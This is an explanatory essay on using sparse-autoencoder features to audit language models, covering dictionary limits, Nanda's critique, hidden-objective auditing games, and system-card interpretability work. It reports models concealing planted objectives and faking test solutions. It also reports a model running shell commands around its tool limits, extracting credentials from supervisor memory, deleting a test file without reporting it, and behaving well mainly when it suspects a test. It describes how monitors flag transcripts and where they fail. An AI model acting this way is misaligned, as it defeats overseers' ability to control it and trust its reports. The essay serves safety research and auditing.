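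Suppose a concept appears on one token in a billion and accounts for half of the variance on that token. If all tokens have about the same variance, a dictionary that misses the concept entirely loses only half a billionth of the total variance, so it could explain 99.999% and still have no feature for the concept. A low percentage is also hard to interpret, because it doesn't show whether the unexplained variance is noise or something that affects the model's behaviour.

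The number of dead features is no better as a test. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out that having few dead features shows only that the dictionary is in use, so researchers have to check separately whether its features match the model's.

### Feature splitting

Some of the extra features in a larger dictionary divide up a concept that a smaller dictionary already covers. The smallest Claude dictionary has one feature for San Francisco, the medium one has two, and the largest has eleven, each for something more specific. Templeton and colleagues call this feature splitting. Other extra features cover something new, such as a group of features about earthquakes in the larger dictionaries that has no nearby counterpart in the smallest one.

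One concept can split into several features, so the share of features a researcher has read is a poor measure of how much of the model they have covered. If every concerning concept had split into eleven features, the upper limit of 36,000 features would correspond to about 3,300 concepts. A researcher who had studied only one of a concept's eleven features would know only part of that concept.

A split can also divide a subject unhelpfully. Templeton and colleagues warn that some of their results might change if the dictionary grouped fine-grained concepts about AI or dishonesty differently, though they had seen no evidence of this. Adding features also doesn't always improve the match with human concepts. In tests on a vision model, *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* reports that the match peaked at 512 features for one SAE design and then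 declined, while for another it kept improving up to about 2,048.

### How absorption leaves holes in a feature

*A is for absorption* (Chanin and colleagues) studies absorption, in which a specific feature activates in place of a general one. The loss function used to train the Claude dictionaries shows why absorption happens.

Suppose the model represents deception with a direction $\mathbf{u}$ and whatever is specific to tax fraud with a direction $\mathbf{v}$. Both have length 1 and are perpendicular. Tax fraud always involves deception, so the activations on a text about it are $\mathbf{u} + \mathbf{v}$. A dictionary could represent them in two ways:

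| | Active features on tax fraud | Reconstruction | Sparsity penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | $\mathbf{u}$ and $\mathbf{v}$, each at strength 1 | exact | $2\lambda$ |
| Absorbed | one feature with direction $\mathbf{u} + \mathbf{v}$, at strength 1 | exact | $1.41\lambda$ |

The combined direction has length $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, so training favours the second version, which has a smaller penalty and the same reconstruction error. The deception feature has to stay inactive on tax fraud, which is possible with the encoder weights $\mathbf{u} - \mathbf{v}$. These give a strength of 1 on other kinds of deception and 0 on tax fraud. Designs that limit the number of active features similarly encourage merging, because combining two features makes room for another.

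Reading more of the texts that activate the deception feature would never reveal that it doesn't respond to tax fraud. To find that out, the researcher would have to think of tax fraud, write about it, and notice that the feature stayed inactive.

### Do the safety features recur?

If dictionaries reliably find the important features, a safety feature in a small dictionary should have a counterpart in a larger one. One forum user checked this for the Claude dictionaries, using the safety features that Templeton and colleagues had published. Of 22 features from the smallest dictionary, seven had a related feature on the list for the largest. The user concluded that SAEs don't find a consistent set of features.

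Another user objected that the published lists were not meant to be complete, and was 80% confident that the largest dictionary had counterparts for at least some of the 22. The objection seems fair because the check compared two selections of features, not the full dictionaries. The check shows that about a third of the features recur, but it leaves the rest uncertain. A better test would compare the directions of all 22 features with every direction in the largest dictionary. Splitting would complicate this comparison, since the nearest match might be only a fragment of the original feature.

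### Training on a chosen domain

Researchers may be able to cover a rare concept with fewer than a billion features by making it more common in the training text. In 2024, Muhamed and colleagues proposed training specialised dictionaries on text from one domain. Suppose a concept appears once in a billion tokens of ordinary text but once in 100,000 tokens of a specialised collection. If the frequency rule applied to the collection, about 100,000 alive features would be enough.

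Safe-SAIL took a similar approach and found its 1,758 safety-related features in only five fairly small dictionaries. Another user in the forum discussion reported that a dictionary trained only on chess data contained only chess features. Both results suggest that the choice of text matters a great deal, though neither comes from a direct comparison with a general dictionary of the same size.

It is unclear how far the frequency rule carries over, because Templeton and colleagues trained their dictionaries on text much like Claude 3 Sonnet's own training text. They therefore couldn't tell whether the presence of a feature depends on how often the concept appears in the SAE's training text or in the model's. If the model's text matters more, a specialised collection of text will help less than the calculation suggests. Researchers also have to choose the domain in advance, so the method is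 of little use against a danger nobody has thought of.

General features may cover some rare cases without any special training. For example, the security vulnerability feature responds to both discussions of vulnerabilities and vulnerable code. Templeton and colleagues hope that features learned from abstract discussions of a safety concern will also respond to specific instances of it, but they call this evidence very preliminary. Absorption can prevent this, because a specific feature can fire instead of the general one on exactly the cases the general one should catch.

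### Concepts made of several features

A dictionary may also represent a concept through a combination of features, without having a single feature for it. Templeton and colleagues point out that features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. Some of the 13 missing boroughs may be represented this way.

How often a concept is best detected by several features together depends on the dictionary's design. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) tested 15 concepts from photographs and Yelp reviews. With ReLU dictionaries, requiring several features to be active at once worked best for 13 of the 15. But when the comparison also included TopK dictionaries, a single TopK feature worked best for 12 of the 15. Concepts also tended to need more features in dictionaries where more features were active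 at a time.

Requiring another feature to be active removes some false matches but can also remove correct ones. If two features each respond to 80% of the relevant texts, and their misses are independent, both are active on only 64% of those texts.

Because features can combine, a dictionary can represent concepts that have no feature of their own, but checking its features one by one can miss what they do together. If two ordinary features can represent New York City, two harmless ones might combine into something dangerous. For example, a feature for "this is a test" and one for "behave well" are unremarkable separately, but a model that used them together might behave well only in tests. Checking every pair would be a far larger task, since twelve million features form about 72 trillion pairs.

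### The hope of checking every feature

Some researchers have hoped to close both gaps through enumerative safety, which means finding every feature and checking each one for danger. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), a study of very small networks, connects the ability to "identify and enumerate over all features" with establishing that a network won't behave in certain harmful ways and with catching problems nobody has thought to look for.

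*Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) suggests that a complete list of a model's features might let safety researchers make claims that cover every possible prompt, such as "a model will never lie". Ordinary tests cover only the prompts someone has tried, and no one can try them all. But a model has a finite number of features, so researchers might be able to check those instead. Olah calls this "a vague, highly speculative idea" and thinks there is a significant chance that it won't work.

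Olah hopes that structure among the features will make their number manageable. Features often come in families, such as a family with one feature for each combination of a word and a language, and a researcher could perhaps study the family instead of every member. Olah compares this to a database, which people can understand without reading every entry.

Language models could also do the reading. At the 2026 price of $23,500 per million features, labelling and testing a billion features would cost about $23.5 million. That is a lot for a research project, but a large AI company could afford it, so cost may not prevent enumeration. Label quality is a more serious problem, given how few labels passed the manual check of Gemma 3 27B. Olah also asks whether people should trust one AI system to audit another. He would prefer an approach that people could carry out themselves, though he accepts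 that this may not be possible.

Even perfect labels for every feature would miss part of what a model does if that part can't be broken down into features. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, points out that a plan to check every feature assumes some strong version of the claim that models are made of features. It concludes that weaker versions of the claim are probably true and the strong ones probably false.

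### Nanda's argument against relying on it

Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, argues in *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (2025) that interpretability won't provide highly reliable safeguards for systems much more capable than people. He was responding to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, whose essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) suggests that looking inside models might make it possible to block all jailbreaks systematically and to find out what dangerous knowledge a model has.

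Nanda used to accept a common argument for this kind of optimism. A deceptive model can say whatever people want to hear, but it would find it much harder to fake its internal activity. He now thinks the argument holds behavioural tests to a stricter standard than interpretability, which has serious problems of its own:

- Dictionaries have errors and miss things, and researchers can misread the features they do find.
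- Nobody knows what a model really computes, so researchers can't measure how much of it they have understood.
- Models seem to contain a long tail of special cases and half-learned rules alongside their cleaner structure. Nanda guesses that deception would be in the clean part, but he isn't sure.
- Failing to find a mechanism for deception doesn't show that there isn't one.

The missing boroughs support the first of these points, and the sampling limit quantifies the last. Training, or the model itself, may also shape the model's internals to avoid the features that people watch.

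Nanda still recommends interpretability as one of several imperfect safeguards, because its mistakes are likely to differ from those of behavioural tests. He makes an exception for a future in which large numbers of AI researchers could inspect every feature in detail, because he doesn't feel able to predict what they would achieve.

One commenter on the essay proposed avoiding the problem of proving a negative by running only the part of a model that researchers understand. If they understood 99.9% of it, they could leave out the rest, along with any deception it contained. Another commenter answered that existing explanations account for perhaps 20% to 50% of the small parts of a model they cover. Nanda added that a reconstruction built from labelled features could still carry hidden information in the features' exact strengths. A label such as "Golden Gate Bridge" doesn't explain why the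 strength is 3.1 on one token and 3.2 on the next, and later layers might use the difference.

Another reply questions whether enumeration is necessary. The commenter expects a nearly aligned model either to hide its remaining flaws or to help its developers fix them. On this view, researchers need to know only whether deception is rising or falling from one model to the next. That is much easier to determine, but it requires a measure that tracks the same thing in every model. A dictionary's deception feature could become less active simply because more specific features had absorbed some of its cases.

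Google DeepMind's interpretability team took a position close to Nanda's in late 2025. It thinks interpretability is poor at giving complete or precise explanations, and aims for "narrow incrimination rather than universal exoneration", which in practice means gathering evidence about why a model took a particular harmful action. In a talk that December, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda described the change as a move from complete understanding towards work that researchers can test on current models.

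An incomplete dictionary can still provide evidence against a model. One reply to Nanda's essay gives the example of a model writing a cake recipe while its features for advanced bioengineering are active. That would be worth investigating even if nobody had read any of the other features.

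## Partial annotation in safety audits

In an alignment audit, auditors look for hidden or unwanted behaviour in a model. They can study only a few features closely, so those few need to lead them to something they would otherwise have missed. Researchers can judge this most easily when they have planted the behaviour, because they then know what the auditors should find.

### A hidden objective and four teams

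In 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran an auditing game on a model with a planted objective, which they had also trained it to conceal. The objective was a form of reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its training scores answers instead of doing what the scores are meant to reward. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams investigated without knowing what they were looking for, and three found the objective.

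Marks and colleagues used two techniques that need no features. One has the model write the user's next message instead of the assistant's, and the other has it continue plain text outside a conversation. A model that has learned to withhold information as the assistant may reveal it in another role.

Semantic search, which looks through text by meaning instead of exact wording, also worked well in the game, Marks wrote in a forum discussion later that year. Methods based on SAEs had at first seemed the best available for this kind of task. He concluded that training data is easier to understand without interpretability than his team had realised. The teams did discover the objective without being told about it, but their success is weak evidence that features were needed to find it. However, semantic search requires the training data, which a developer has and an outside auditor usually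 doesn't.

Language models do much worse at the same game. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), an automated investigator with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools solved it in 13% of attempts under realistic conditions.

A later forum note, *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession*, uses a replica of the model and 3,573 pairs of answers, in which one answer hides the objective and the other admits it. Comparing them can show what concealment looks like inside this model, but only because someone already knew the objective and could sort the answers.

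### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

A single game gives little evidence about which tools work, and people can't play it again once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built 56 target models from Llama 3.3 70B and used another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the investigator.

Each target has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or inventing citations about AI safety. To plant each behaviour, the researchers trained some targets on 3,000 conversations that demonstrate it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 invented documents that describe it. They then trained each target not to confess, using one of two methods. The harder method penalises confessions directly, while the easier one only shows the model examples of answers that don't confess.

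The investigator questions a target until it has written 25,000 tokens, then makes ten guesses. A run succeeds if any guess describes the hidden behaviour. Each combination of target and tool gets 16 runs.

For the feature tool, the researchers ran each target on 50 general questions and recorded the 50 strongest features at every token. If the questions averaged 20 tokens, this would produce 50,000 entries. The tool shortened the list by having a language model judge whether the features at each token had a common theme, and discarding the tokens where they didn't.

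The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation alone. Features helped little on any type of target. The best tool raised the success rate to 58.0%. It had a second language model write many varied openings, let the target continue each one as plain text, and gave the investigator all the results.

### One case where features helped

Features did clearly help with one target, which had learned from invented documents to express scepticism about AI regulation when discussing specific laws. The tool showed features about AI governance and criticism of government, and the investigator then asked about AI policy until the bias appeared.

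| Tool, in addition to conversation | Successful runs out of 16 |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| SAE features | 8 |
| Descriptions of activations in words | 14 |
| Supplying the start of the target's answers | 15 |
| Having the target continue plain text | 15 |

In the last two rows, a second language model wrote the openings. Features led to a discovery that conversation alone nearly always missed, but three other tools did better. The target was one of 12 that Sheshadri and colleagues had used to develop and adjust their tools, so this result may overstate how well they all work.

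A relevant feature can fail to help the investigator. Another target had learned to write programs that recognise the test cases and return the expected answers without solving the problem. The tool showed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was a good clue, but the investigator asked generic questions about puzzles and code and never checked for faked solutions.

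A stronger investigator might make better use of such clues. The planted behaviours may also be easier to find than real ones, because narrow fine-tuning leaves unusually clear traces. But Sheshadri and colleagues note that in an earlier game, questioning a model was not enough to identify sandbagging, or deliberately poor performance on tests. Success in finding planted opinions and habits therefore doesn't show that auditors can manage without access to a model's internals.

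### Features that grew during training

Developers also audit models in which nobody has planted anything. They publish some of the results in system cards, which are reports on a new model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the company's first to include interpretability tests.

The main subject was evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. During training, Sonnet 4.5 had begun to state more often that a scenario looked like a test, and models rarely do anything harmful after such a statement. If the model also recognised tests without mentioning it, good test results might not predict its behaviour in real use.

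Anthropic used model diffing to look for internal changes. As in OpenAI's work on emergent misalignment, the researchers ranked features by how much their average strength had increased. They compared an early snapshot from post-training with the final model, using a single SAE for the middle layer after checking that it worked about equally well on different snapshots. For the features that interested them, they read the text that activated each one, looked at the output words it promoted, and wrote a label by hand. Most other features kept their automatic labels.

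The dictionary must have more than a million features, because the card lists one numbered 1,016,802. Four features near the top of the rankings seemed related to artificial situations. This table gives their ranks on four sets of scenarios meant to elicit misbehavior from the model. A dash marks any rank below the top ten.

| Feature | General temptations | Blackmail | Research sabotage | Financial crime |
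|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake or suspicious content | 1 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Machine-generated text | 9 | 1 | 8 | – |
| Rationalism and AI safety | – | 2 | – | 9 |
| Fictional content and entities | – | 7 | – | – |

The third feature responds to discussions of AI safety and to the online Rationalist movement, where such discussions are common. On the general set, the researchers measured only the prompts, so the increase there can't come from the model's own remarks about being tested.

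The four features fill ten of the 40 places in these rankings. Most of the other places went to features for things like document formatting, code and storytelling, so someone still had to decide which increases mattered. For example, a feature for sexual roleplay had the largest increase on the financial-crime scenarios, but Anthropic left it out of the experiments that followed.

### Suppressing evaluation awareness

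To test whether these features affect behaviour, Anthropic steered the model away from them. At every token, the researchers changed the activations $\mathbf{x}$ to

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - c\,r\,\frac{\mathbf{d}_i}{|\mathbf{d}_i|}$$

where $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the feature's direction, $r$ is the average length of the activation vectors, and $c$ sets the strength. This subtracts the same amount whether or not the feature is active. It can therefore push the model beyond "no sign of fakery" towards treating the situation as real.

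They tried the four features in the table and six others related to fiction, simulations or tests. They also made four directions without the dictionary, by subtracting the model's activations on one sentence from those on another. In one pair, one sentence stated that the scenario to follow was fictional and the other stated that it was real.

On 100 prompts from the general set, the unsteered model called the scenario a test more than 80% of the time and never misbehaved. Suppressing any of the 14 directions made such remarks less common, and suppressing some of them also made the model misbehave, in up to 8% or 9% of cases. Steering with ten random features at the same strength reduced the remarks by less and never produced misbehaviour, so the strength of the steering alone does not explain the result.

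Most of the effects were small. Many directions produced misbehaviour in 1% to 5% of cases or not at all, though an observed rate of zero in 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. The rate rose to a few percent on the research-sabotage prompts but stayed at zero on the financial-crime prompts. Even with its awareness suppressed, the final model behaved no worse than Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved on about 11% of the general set.

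In longer simulated conversations, the "fake or suspicious content" feature had one of the stronger effects. In one conversation, the model managed a mine and learned that the mine's runoff was poisoning nearby villages. Without steering, the model called the scenario a test and declined to take part. With the feature suppressed, it kept production going and described the harm to the villagers as a manageable trade-off.

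To see how much the four features matter without steering, Anthropic tested whether their activity could predict which of 1,000 answers were bad. The answers came from an earlier snapshot of the model, which misbehaved more often. Among answers that didn't mention a test, the features' activity predicted the bad ones only slightly better than chance.

The model's remarks had already shown that it was increasingly aware of being evaluated, and the features confirmed that something related was changing inside it. The suppression experiments provided new evidence that this awareness partly explains the model's good behaviour. Anthropic also found no features for deception or secrecy among those that changed, but this is weak reassurance because a feature dictionary and a ranking can miss a lot.

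A method without features supported the same conclusion. If $\ell_{\text{final}}$ and $\ell_{\text{earlier}}$ are the scores that two versions of a model give to each possible next token, then

$$\ell_{\text{amplified}} = \ell_{\text{final}} + \alpha\,(\ell_{\text{final}} - \ell_{\text{earlier}})$$

exaggerates whatever changed between them. With $\alpha$ above zero, the amplified Sonnet 4.5 called scenarios tests more often, and often earlier in its answer.

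### Contrastive prompts

The Sonnet 4.5 comparison needed two snapshots of the model. For the Claude Opus 4.6 system card, Anthropic used contrastive prompts to isolate groups of relevant features, on the same principle as Safe-SAIL's contrast pairs. Anthropic describes this as one of several workarounds with varying success, and still finds studying conversations through features unwieldy.

Researchers can also use pairs of contrasting prompts instead of the dictionary. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos Preview describes repeating the suppression test with three directions made entirely from such pairs. One set of pairs contrasts an agent that recognises a test with one that doesn't. The other two sets concern being monitored and behaving differently when observed. As a control, the researchers used pairs unrelated to safety, such as a train arriving at a station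 and a train leaving it.

Suppressing the three directions in an early version of the model moderately increased misbehaviour, mostly cooperation with people who wanted to misuse it, but had little effect on deception or power-seeking. This test followed the approach of the earlier cards, including the one for Opus 4.6, but it required no features and so no labels.

### Monitoring training with chosen features

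For Mythos Preview, Anthropic also used features to decide which training transcripts people should read. A transcript is the full record of one attempt at a task, and training produces far too many to review by hand. The procedure had six steps:

1. The researchers listed concepts in advance, including reward hacking, unsafe behaviour, deception, evaluation awareness and distress.
2. An automated pipeline wrote contrast pairs for the concepts, and the researchers used these to find matching features. They added some features that had stood out in transcripts they had already investigated.
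3. They regularly sampled transcripts from post-training and recorded the highest strength that each chosen feature reached anywhere in the transcript.
4. They flagged a transcript if this maximum fell in the 99th percentile of a calibration set, a collection of transcripts used for comparison.
5. Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into clusters. The researchers removed clusters where the feature was active for a dull reason, for example because the model was reading about deception or writing fiction about it.
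6. They filtered the remaining clusters for notable or concerning behaviour and read the worst ones themselves.

In symbols, feature $i$ flags a transcript $T$ if

$$\max_{t \in T} f_i(\mathbf{x}_t) > q_i$$

where $f_i(\mathbf{x}_t)$ is the feature's strength at token $t$ and $q_i$ is the value that only 1% of calibration transcripts exceed. Using the maximum means that a single revealing moment in a long transcript is enough.

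The threshold also guarantees many false alarms. Each feature flags about 1% of transcripts that resemble the calibration set, however harmless they are. With 100 chosen features whose activity was independent, $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or 63%, of harmless transcripts would exceed at least one threshold. The real share would be lower because features for similar concepts overlap, but the example shows why the method needs clustering. A relative threshold can also miss a kind of misbehaviour that is already common in the calibration set, because its frequency there raises $q_i$.

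Anthropic gives three examples from the many transcripts that this process brought up:

- The model searched its file system for information on how the task would be scored, and eventually found the grading criteria. A "strategic manipulation" feature was active during the search.
- The model had to complete a task in a web browser but decided that its tools were inadequate. It opened the computer's application finder and used it to run shell commands directly. Features for stealthy investigation and for bypassing security were active.
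- The model had to delete some files, but a bug in the training task had left it without a deletion tool, so it emptied the files instead. A feature for guilt and shame was active while it considered this.

The third transcript is the most interesting case for features because its solution was valid and a reviewer might well have approved it. Anthropic worries that rewarding the model for something it represents as wrong could teach it to ignore restrictions elsewhere. The company says it sometimes fixed problems that the monitoring revealed, but never used feature activity directly as a training signal.

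These are discoveries of individual incidents, since nobody had picked out the transcripts beforehand, but the researchers had already listed or seen most of the kinds of behaviour involved. Anthropic doesn't report how many flagged transcripts turned out to be concerning, or how many of them a language model would have found by reading the text alone. Both figures would help show what the features add.

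### Starting from destructive actions

Another part of the Mythos Preview investigation began with a known behaviour. Early versions of the model sometimes took reckless steps to complete a task. In one session, a user wanted a signed commit (a code change that carries proof of its origin), but the model lacked the credentials. When the user insisted that the model had managed it before, it searched for access tokens and finally tried to extract them from the memory of the program supervising it.

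A feature for security risks and data leaks activated when the model first inspected the running programs, and a feature for unsafe code peaked when the model proposed reading the memory. Anthropic takes this as evidence that the model represented the actions as risky, but not as clear evidence that it represented them as wrong. The features helped explain an incident that was already known.

Contrary to what its label suggests, strengthening the unsafe-code feature made the model less likely to hunt for credentials, because the model more often identified the task as unsafe and refused. Weakening the feature also reduced the hunting, apparently because the model no longer considered that approach and worked on the task in ordinary ways. With some similar features, moderate strengthening increased the bad behaviour, while further strengthening led to refusal. An annotation that records only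 "unsafe code", or only the result of steering at one strength, would mislead anyone using the feature.

To find out what makes destructive actions more likely, Anthropic's researchers cut transcripts off just before such an action and had the model continue. They steered it with many directions, including SAE features that seemed relevant. Three groups of directions had reliable effects, and Anthropic describes all of them in terms of emotions or personality traits. The researchers had found these directions by contrasting texts or differently prompted models, not from the SAE dictionary. Steering toward peaceful and relaxed emotions made the model deliberate less and act destructively more often, though few auditors choosing features by label would have looked at "relaxed" first. Frustration and paranoia had the opposite effect, as did traits such as caution and perfectionism.

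Features were less useful for explaining how training had changed this behaviour. Anthropic found no clear relationship between how much a feature's activity had shifted and how much steering with it affected the model. In some cases, the researchers instead traced the behaviour to particular training examples by searching the data for key phrases or commands. A search of the training data had also substituted for interpretability in the hidden-objective game.

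### Features against a simple probe

Auditors who already have examples of what they want to detect can skip the dictionary and train a linear classifier, called a linear probe, directly on the activations. In a 2025 research update from Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared such probes with SAE features at detecting harmful intent. They used layer 20 activations from the chat version of Gemma 2 9B.

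The probe had to recognise what the user wanted, whether or not the model refused. The researchers made this harder by adding jailbreaks to some harmful requests. They made other requests harmless by adding instructions, such as asking only how many words the request contained. They trained on 4,046 examples and kept 3,850 for a final test with different prompt sources, jailbreaks and harmless instructions. They expected features to do well on this test because a classifier based on a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in its training data.

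Instead, the linear probe achieved an AUROC above 0.999 on the new prompts, meaning that it ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one more than 99.9% of the time. No single feature matched it, though the best came close in some cases. Classifiers using five or more features were nearly perfect on prompts like the training examples but transferred less well to the new ones.

The original dictionaries might have been at a disadvantage because their training text contained no answers written by the chat model, so Smith and colleagues trained them further on real chat conversations. The features improved but still fell short, partly because the SAE loses information. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstructions performed worse on the new prompts than one trained on the original activations, by 0.048 with the original dictionary and 0.039 with the improved one.

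Features still helped the researchers find a flaw in the training data. A feature that responds to question marks performed well on an early version of the data, which led them to notice that only the harmless prompts contained questions. They corrected this and similar differences before the final comparison, so the linear probe benefited too. Other researchers have found such accidental patterns without features, by reading the texts that a linear probe scores highest.

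The result bears directly on the monitoring of Mythos Preview. Anthropic had contrast pairs for its chosen concepts and could have trained probes on them, but it doesn't report comparing probes with features. Unlike a bare score, a feature gives a reviewer other texts that activate it, which may explain the alarm.

### Replies to the probe result

DeepMind's team concluded that it should put less effort into improving SAEs. In the discussion that followed, Marks objected that the experiment didn't test what people hope to get from features. He argued that limiting a classifier to a few features might not make it generalise better, even with a perfect dictionary. He thinks a fair test would have a person read the features that a classifier relies on and remove those that shouldn't matter.

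Marks and others tried this on a classifier that predicted people's occupations from short biographies and had learned to rely on gender. They corrected it by removing features related to gender, without using any data that separated gender from occupation. Marks concedes that deleting gendered words from the biographies also works well, so the task was easier than it had looked. But he thinks the approach could help where no such shortcut exists. For example, an auditor might want to separate a model's representation of the right answer from its representation of what the user believes, and most ordinary data doesn't distinguish the two. Another commenter doubted that this would come up often in practice, since researchers could put the effort into creating suitable data instead.

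Nanda answered that the probe experiment was only one reason the team changed its mind. Other attempts to apply features had also failed, and most of the successes seemed narrow or contrived. One exception was work at Anthropic in which features were slightly better than probes at detecting misuse of biology. He and Marks both think features can help suggest hypotheses. Smith and colleagues also single out the hidden-objective audit as the kind of exploratory work where features could remain worthwhile.

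Training a linear probe requires labeled examples, so auditors must already know which concept they are looking for. DeepMind's experiment therefore shows that features are a poor choice for detecting a concept that auditors can already give examples of, but it doesn't show how well features reveal a concept that nobody has thought of.

### Describing activations in words

Some newer methods need neither the labelled examples nor the dictionary. They train a language model to describe what the activations at one token represent. Karvonen and colleagues' version, called an activation oracle, lets the user ask questions about the activations. Anthropic calls its own version an activation verbalizer, and used unsupervised training to build it from an earlier version of Mythos Preview.

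In one example, the model had to complete a task without macros, which are small programs that automate steps. It used them anyway and put the line `No_macro_used=True`, which had no function, at the top of its script. The verbalizer's descriptions of that line mentioned a marker meant for "potential checkers" and a trick to hide intent, although the model's own text contained nothing about being graded.

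In another case, the model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its solution broke a sixth test, so it deleted that test's file and didn't mention this in its report. About 10% of the descriptions referred to a grader. SAE features for rule-breaking were active during the deletion, but Anthropic found none for awareness of a grader and suspects that the dictionary is too small to have learned one. The transcripts already showed the macros and the deletion, so the descriptions added a possible motive. Anthropic did not test whether that motive influenced what the model did.

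Auditors can also use verbal descriptions to measure how common something is. Anthropic applied the verbalizer to the colon after the word "Assistant", where the model often stores information about the answer it is about to give. In simulated audits, excluding scenarios that openly mentioned testing, 7.6% of the model's turns showed evaluation awareness, most of it unexpressed. Only seven of about 2,700 turns from real coding sessions at the company showed it. A direction made from contrast pairs agreed only weakly with these results, so at least one of the two methods must be unreliable.

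Anthropic warns that the verbalizer can invent details, including things that never appeared in the text. Anthropic therefore gives more weight to a concept that recurs across several tokens than to any single description. Recurrence helps filter out random errors, but a verbalizer that tends to mention tests would repeat that error across tokens. The low rate of such mentions in the coding sessions is some evidence against this tendency.

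The behaviours in *AuditBench* were planted, so audit results can be checked against known answers. Activation oracles were among the strongest tools that use a model's internals, and they beat plain conversation on eight of the 14 behaviours. On the target that was sceptical of AI regulation, they succeeded in 14 runs, while features succeeded in eight. But Sheshadri and colleagues found that on targets with the harder training against confession, tools that use internals did slightly worse on average than conversation alone.

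These methods let an audit begin without first labeling millions of features, but someone still has to choose which transcripts and tokens to describe. Sheshadri and colleagues had to filter their oracle's output in several stages, as they did with features, before an investigator could use it. Researchers also can't strengthen or suppress a description to see what it causes, because it isn't a direction in activation space. To test whether thoughts about a grader led the model to delete the file, Anthropic would first have to find a direction for those thoughts, either in a larger dictionary or by contrasting prompts.
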